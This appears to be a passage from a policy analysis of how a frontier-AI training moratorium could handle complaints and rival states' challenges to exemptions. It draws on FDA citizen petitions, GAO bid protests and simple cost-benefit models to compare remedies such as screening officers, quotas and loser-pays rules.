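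Allowing complaints could also make exemptions more acceptable to the public. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI in 2026 (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). People who had campaigned for a ban would distrust exemptions granted in secret, but a reasoned answer to their complaints might satisfy some of them.

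A group that opposes all frontier training could sincerely object to every exemption, and could use AI tools to write a long technical complaint about each one in minutes. The six to ten complaints a year at the World Bank and under the Aarhus Convention are therefore a poor guide to how many an AI body would get. Officials sometimes exaggerate this sort of problem, though. ELUK (2025), which speaks for British environmental groups, argues that the statistics did not support a government review's premise that "inappropriate" lawsuits were delaying big infrastructure projects, although its members have an interest in keeping lawsuits against such projects easy to bring.

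Secrecy is a harder problem. The Canadian scientist can't see the training code, so she may complain about something the inspectors have already ruled out. If the reviewing body let complainants see the file, a competitor could complain just to read it. Even a detailed reply to a complaint could reveal a valuable or dangerous training method.

A rival company or government could also pay a campaign group to complain for it. But a rival's complaint can be correct, and banning such complaints would lose useful information. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models reportedly began with a private warning from Amazon, a competitor. The warning may have been justified, but the government published no findings, so outsiders could not check. A moratorium should let competitors complain, but an independent expert should confirm the main facts before anyone stops a training run over a complaint.

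### Filters

Drafters could screen out bad complaints in several ways:

| Filter | What it would keep out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of expertise | Complaints from people who misunderstand the training plan | A rival laboratory passes, while an accountant who has seen invoices for undeclared chips fails |
| Disclosure of funding | Groups that hide a sponsor | Donors in repressive countries could face reprisals |
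| Proof of personal harm, as at the World Bank | People with no connection to the project | Almost nobody could show harm from a model that does not exist yet |
| A minimum age for groups, as in the EU | Groups set up for a single fight | A patient government could set one up early, and new groups with good evidence would have to wait |
| Advance notice, such as the 60 days the NAACP gave xAI | Disputes that the developer would settle if asked | The notice uses up two-thirds of a three-month run |
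| A screening officer | Complaints with no new evidence or argument | The officer could be biased or overworked |

A fee would also reduce the number of complaints, but it would deter a lone scientist more than a rival government. The UN carbon market's supervisors dropped fees for people with grievances.

A screening officer seems the best of these, because the officer would judge complaints by their content rather than by who wrote them. The officer could read the confidential file, as the UN sanctions Ombudsperson reads secret evidence. The officer could then tell the Canadian scientist, without describing the tests, that inspectors had tested for the problem she feared. Complainants could name their funders to the officer in confidence. The officer would then know to check a rival's claims more carefully, and donors would be safer than if their names were public.

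Screening would also save a lot of work. Suppose the reviewing body gets 100 complaints a year, and a full review takes three experts 20 working days each. Reviewing them all would take 6,000 days, or about 27 full-time experts. If an officer spent two days on each complaint and sent ten to full review, the total would be 800 days, or fewer than four people. Some of the 90 rejected complaints may be valid, so the officer should publish a short reason for each rejection, with secrets removed, and let the complainant resubmit with new evidence.

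The officer might have five working days to screen a complaint from an outsider. If the complaint raised something new, the Technical Body would have to re-examine the run and publish a short answer, as it would after an objection by three states. The complaint would not stop the run by itself, but the officer could ask the duty judge for a pause if the evidence were strong enough.

None of these filters should apply to insiders who report cheating. An accountant with invoices as evidence, for example, should be able to submit them anonymously and leave the analysis to the Technical Body.

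The United States and China would both want a say in choosing the officer, and either might prefer someone timid. The World Bank faces a similar problem. In June 2026 its boards decided to replace the Inspection Panel and its sister bodies with a single mechanism under one director general (World Bank (2026)). The two scholars had argued for keeping a panel of three, partly because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. Three screening officers from different countries would be harder to intimidate than one if any of them could pass a complaint on, but they would probably let more weak complaints through.

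## Could rivals use challenges to slow each other's AI programs?

Rivals could do this if filing a challenge were enough to stop a training run. A government that expected to lose would still get weeks of delay, which might be all it wanted. Makers of brand-name drugs in the United States seem to have used petitions this way against cheaper competitors, and they nearly always lose. Companies that lose US government contracts can stop a competitor's work by protesting. But they protest few awards, and about half of their protests win them something. Rival governments would probably behave more like the drug companies, because delay alone would help them a lot.

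### When would a weak challenge pay?

Suppose the United States is thinking of challenging the Chinese carmaker's exemption and has little evidence. Filing is worthwhile if

qB + vD > c

Here q is the chance that the United States wins, B is what it gains if it wins, v is what it gains from each day of delay, and D is the number of days. The last term, c, is what it loses by filing, including from whatever China does in return.

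As an invented example, suppose the United States can challenge a rival's training run at a cost of $10 million. It has a 5% chance of winning $100 million, the case takes 60 days, and each day of delay to the run is worth $1 million to it. If filing stops the run, the United States can expect $5 million from the chance of winning and $60 million from the delay, for a total of $65 million. If the run continues during the case, the United States can expect only $5 million, which is less than the cost of the challenge, so filing isn't worthwhile.

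The merits of the challenge hardly matter in the first case, because even with no chance of winning, the United States would get a delay worth $60 million for $10 million. With the original 5% chance of winning, the challenge is worth more than it costs if the stop lasts more than five days.

The model leaves out some important things. American officials may sincerely believe that the carmaker's run is dangerous, and so value delay for the same reason the treaty exists. The equation does not distinguish them from officials who only want American carmakers to catch up, and one government may well contain both. The model also covers a single challenge, whereas the United States and China would deal with each other for years. It also omits what a challenger might learn from the carmaker's file.

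### Petitions against generic drugs

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name one, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve it before anyone can sell it. Anybody can send the FDA a "citizen petition" raising a concern about a drug's safety or effectiveness. Agencies created these petitions in the 1970s to give ordinary people a voice.

Petitions are useful to a company about to lose a monopoly. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug with American sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. If competition would have cut that revenue by only 10%, each day of delay was worth about $2.2 million, and 150 days were worth about $325 million, which is surely much more than a petition costs to write.

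The FDA rejects most citizen petitions. Carrier and Wander's *Citizen Petitions* (2012) covered those filed between 2001 and 2010. The FDA denied 130 of the 161 it clearly answered, or 81%, according to FDA Law Blog's *New Study Examines Citizen Petitions* (2012). That figure leaves out 16 mixed decisions and 81 petitions for which Carrier and Wander found no response, so the true rate could be rather different. A later study covered only petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 against pending generics. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016). Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018) reports that the FDA denied 92% of the petitions, and 98% of those filed within six months of the end of a drug's patent or other legal protection. Bayer filed one petition the day before a patent expired.

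Late petitions delay a competitor the most. Generics in Feldman and colleagues' data took about four years to approve, so the FDA could deal with an early petition while it was still reviewing the drug. A petition filed near the end of the review can delay approval by the full time the FDA takes to answer it. Feldman and colleagues found 249 petitions filed between 2000 and 2012 that could have delayed a generic, about 14% of all citizen petitions. Of the 158 they could match to an approval date, the largest group, 33 petitions, came in the last six months before approval.

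This pattern raises suspicion of abuse, but the data behind it are incomplete. Feldman and colleagues could study only generics that the FDA eventually approved, because the agency does not publish failed applications. The data therefore leave out any petition that exposed a real fault and kept a bad generic off the market.

### What did Congress change?

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to answer a petition against a pending generic, and cut this to 150 days in 2012. The FDA may delay a generic's approval because of a petition only if public health requires it. Petitioners must certify that they did not delay filing, and the FDA may immediately reject a petition that is mainly meant to cause delay and raises no valid issue on its face.

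The deadline ended the worst delays, in which petitions had stayed open for years, but it did not discourage companies from filing. Based on Feldman and colleagues' counts, 28% of petitions before the reform were filed in the year before the generic's approval, compared with 46% afterwards. The deadline probably caused part of that rise, because it shortened the time between a petition and the approval that followed. Generics that faced petitions took about 51 months to approve after the reform, up from 47, but the FDA's backlog of applications was also growing in those years.

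Nobody knows how much delay petitions now cause. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but it does not count a delay if it answers the petition within the deadline. Carrier points out that the FDA often rejects a petition and approves the generic on the same day. In those cases, the generic may have only just become ready for approval, or the petition may have held it up.

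As of 2018, the FDA had never used its power to reject a petition immediately. The agency cannot tell a company's purpose from its petition, and a technical complaint usually looks plausible at first glance. Officials also worry about dismissing a warning that turns out to be right. Officials screening complaints about AI would have the same worry, with more at stake.

In February 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued Shire ViroPharma for making 43 submissions to the FDA about Vancocin, an antibiotic. Of these, 24 supported a single petition, which ViroPharma filed in March 2006 and the FDA denied in April 2012, the same day it approved the first generics. The commission said the submissions had no supporting clinical data and had cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. It lost in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) because a federal appeals court held that the law it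 had used covers only violations that are happening or about to happen, and ViroPharma had stopped five years before the lawsuit. The court did not decide whether ViroPharma's petitions were an abuse.

Petitions seem to have caused delay even though filing one has never automatically stopped an approval. A cautious official who receives a safety complaint will want to answer it before signing the approval, and the Technical Body's experts would probably want to do the same if someone complained that a driving model might be dangerous. The treaty should therefore state that training may start on the approved date unless a panel or duty judge orders otherwise. The Technical Body would also need separate staff for challenges. The FDA has complained that petitions take its experts away from other work, so many weak challenges could slow every application, even uncontested ones.

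### Protests over US government contracts

A timely protest to GAO normally stops work on a contract, so the model would predict many weak protests. GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025. It decided 380 on the merits and upheld 53 of those, or 14%.

The protesters did much better than that suggests, getting some relief in 52% of cases, because agencies often take what GAO calls corrective action, such as evaluating the bids again, before GAO rules. Those figures imply more than 800 cases of corrective action in the year. The number of flawed contracts was lower, since GAO counts each filing separately and several can concern one contract. Agencies don't have to explain why they take corrective action, and some may have wanted to avoid a dispute.

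Bid protests have become less common. GAO handled 2,789 cases in fiscal year 2016 and about 1,100 fewer in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025). The main exception was 2023, when cases increased. *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) attributes that increase to one large procurement. The latest fall may not reflect a change in companies' behaviour, since Covington's *GAO’s Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) suggests that protests fell because the government awarded fewer contracts.

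The research organisation RAND found in *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (2018) that companies protested against fewer than 0.3% of defence contracts. Protests increased between 2008 and 2016, but protesters' success rate stayed about the same, which RAND took as a sign that companies were not filing more weak cases.

The model may explain why these companies show more restraint than drug makers. Most losing bidders want the contract and gain nothing from delay, so v is close to zero for them. They also want to sell to the same agency again. The exception is a company that holds the old contract and may keep the work while the protest lasts. Life Science Logistics, which ran the government's medical warehouse when it protested in 2023, had an obvious interest in delay, but GAO also found that its protest was justified.

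A rival government has the same incentive as the drug maker to file challenges, because it gains from delay even when it loses. It also has less reason than a contractor to stay on good terms with the other side, so the low number of procurement protests is weak evidence that rivals would file few challenges.

### What does a low success rate prove?

Honest challengers can lose 92% of their challenges, so a denial rate that high does not by itself show bad faith. In US procurement, agencies concede many of the strongest protests before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) rules, so the protests it decides are weaker on average. GAO upholds 14% of those, a rate that badly understates how often protests have merit.

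A state may also be right to bring a challenge that it will probably lose, such as one with a 5% chance of success, if the possible harm is large enough. A body that punished states for losing would discourage them from raising this kind of risk.

We cannot tell from the overall success rate how many challenges are sincere and how many are cynical attempts to slow a rival. Suppose sincere challenges succeed 20% of the time and cynical ones 5% of the time. An overall rate of 8% would then mean that one challenge in five was sincere. But if sincere challenges succeeded 8% of the time, the same overall rate could mean that all of them were sincere.

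The way a state conducts its challenge is a more informative sign of its motive. A reviewing body could check whether the state withheld its evidence until just before training began, or filed a new complaint each time it lost one. It could also offer to hear the case quickly while the run continued. A state that feared the model would have reason to object to the run continuing but would still want the hearing, while a state that wanted only delay would have little reason to pursue the case.

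### Does the threat of a challenge improve decisions?

Corrective action in procurement is the best evidence that challenges catch mistakes. In 2025 GAO most often upheld protests because the technical evaluation was unreasonable, so outsiders with a stake in the result can evidently find technical errors that officials missed. In one case, over portable satellite terminals for the Air Force, officials told bidders that the equipment had to be certified when they submitted their proposals. So ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for about $300 million, and lost to a company that offered an uncertified one for about $180 million. ATP said it would have proposed a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait.

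It is harder to show that officials make fewer mistakes because they expect a protest, since an avoided mistake leaves no record. They probably take more care over their reasons. Researchers could test this by comparing orders just above and just below the value at which companies gain the right to protest. The same pressure could also make officials timid. A reviewer at the Technical Body who expected a challenge from Washington or Beijing might refuse a useful medical model because a refusal would be easier to defend.

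Explaining decisions better may also reduce the number of challenges. According to Washington Technology, GAO has suggested that protests have fallen partly because defence officials now give losing bidders fuller debriefings on why they lost. That is only a correlation, but giving states the Technical Body's reasons at the start of the objection period would take little effort.

### Comparing the remedies

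The table shows how six remedies would change the weak American challenge above, which would otherwise stop the run for 60 days and bring a net gain of $55 million. The honest challenger in the last column has the same costs and stands to win the same $100 million, but gains nothing from delay.

| Remedy | Weak challenger | Honest challenger |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million fee | Still gains $54 million | A small state might not pay it |
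| Loser pays | Gives up if the bill is above about $58 million | Needs a 43% chance of winning, up from 10% |
| Three challenges a year | Uses them on the runs it most wants to delay | May have none left when it needs one |
| A ruling within 30 days | Still gains $25 million | Gets a faster answer |
| Early dismissal, with the run continuing meanwhile | Gives up if screeners reject at least 11 in 12 weak challenges | Has to bring evidence at the start |
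| A fine for bad faith, provable one time in ten | Gives up if the fine is above $550 million | Runs a small risk of a wrong finding |

A **loser-pays** rule does the most damage to honest challengers. A bill large enough to deter a cynical government would also deter a sincere one with a 40% chance of being right. The United States has little experience with the idea. In 2017 Congress ordered a pilot programme in which large defence contractors would pay the Pentagon's costs when the Government Accountability Office denied their bid protests, but it repealed the programme at the start of 2021, before the Pentagon had run it.

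**Quotas** on challenges limit the total delay they can cause, much as the MIRI draft caps inspections at 20 a year. In professional tennis, players who challenged a line call and were right kept the challenge. A treaty could make its quota fairer in the same way, by counting only the challenges that a panel dismissed as baseless. States would then have a reason to save their quota for complaints they believed.

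Fixed deadlines are only a partial fix. A five-day limit would remove the profit in the example, but it would be too short to review a large training file. The FDA's 150-day limit would outlast a three-month training run. Deadlines can also slip. When the US government shut down in October 2025, GAO had 249 protests in progress and extended its deadlines by up to 43 days, according to its report for fiscal year 2026. An AI panel should have at least a year's budget in hand, or a large contributor could lengthen every delay by withholding money.

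Fines for bad-faith challenges require proof of motive. The FDA's power to reject bad-faith petitions failed because it required the same proof. The International Court of Justice avoided this problem in the whaling case by examining the design of Japan's research instead of its officials' motives. A panel could similarly judge a challenge by whether the file contains specific new evidence.

**Early dismissal** looks like the best of these remedies, provided that filing does not stop the run before a screener has read the complaint. GAO closes most of its cases without a ruling on the merits. In 2025, roughly 500 ended with neither a ruling nor any relief for the protester, because GAO dismissed them or the protester withdrew. In another 53 cases, GAO used alternative dispute resolution, in which its lawyers may tell the two sides who is likely to win. This settled 91% of them. Such a warning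 should work on a state that wants to win, but it would have no effect on one that files to cause delay.

The screeners would have to catch nearly all weak challenges. If more than one in 12 got through and stopped a run for 60 days, filing them would again be profitable on average. If a day's delay were worth $10 million to the challenger instead of $1 million, filing would be profitable even if only one in 100 got through.

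Screening itself need not delay training. In a 30-day objection period, the rules could require states to file by day 25 and a screener to rule by day 30, before training was due to begin. Only challenges with real evidence would then postpone the start. This is stricter than letting every challenge filed in the objection period postpone it, but a fixed filing date would remove the kind of advantage that drug companies gain by waiting to file. A state that learned something new after the deadline could still go to the duty judge.

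If work continues during a challenge, an honest challenger may win too late. ATP missed the five-day window for an automatic stay, so the competitor kept working on the satellite terminals. GAO ruled for ATP in December 2024. The Air Force did not dispute the ruling, but it refused to reopen the contract because of the cost and delay, and ATP got back only the cost of its protest. GAO said this left the company "with no effective relief". GAO's recommendation in the case was the only one that an agency declined to carry out fully that year, and there were none in 2026.

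### When the challenger is a great power

The United States or China could easily afford a $58 million bill, and either could refuse to pay a fine of any size. Early dismissals and quotas do not need the challenger's cooperation, because the reviewing body can dismiss a complaint or decline to register one that exceeds the quota. Both remedies would still need screeners and judges whom neither government could remove.

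None of them would help while an inspector could still block a run by withholding a signature, as the MIRI draft allows. In the model, c is then close to zero, so any benefit from delay is enough to make blocking worthwhile. The United States used a similar power freely, placing most of the holds on Iraq's contracts. Negotiators worried about abusive challenges would do better to start by limiting the inspectors' power.

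Fear of retaliation might restrain the two governments more than any penalty. Suppose each has one exempted run a year, and a weak challenge brings the challenger a net $55 million and costs the other side $90 million. If both file every year, each loses $35 million a year compared with neither filing. If one government filed first and its rival retaliated every year after that, the first government would gain $55 million in the first year and lose $35 million in each later year. It should therefore refrain from filing if it values each year at least 61% as much as the year before.

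That condition is easy to meet when only money is involved, but harder if a government expects the treaty to collapse soon. With only one year left, it would gain $55 million and lose $35 million. A government that thought the next few training runs would decide which country led in AI might reason similarly. Retaliation also works only if both sides have runs to lose, so a country with no exemptions of its own would risk little by obstructing the other's.

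Fear of retaliation might also stop rivals from challenging exemptions that worry them. If the United States and China each learned that a challenge would bring one in return, an American laboratory's 10^26 FLOP "safety research" and a Chinese model of the same size could both go ahead without a complaint from either government. Third countries and whistleblowers would then have to raise the alarm, which is a good reason to keep fees low and to avoid any rule that makes the loser pay.
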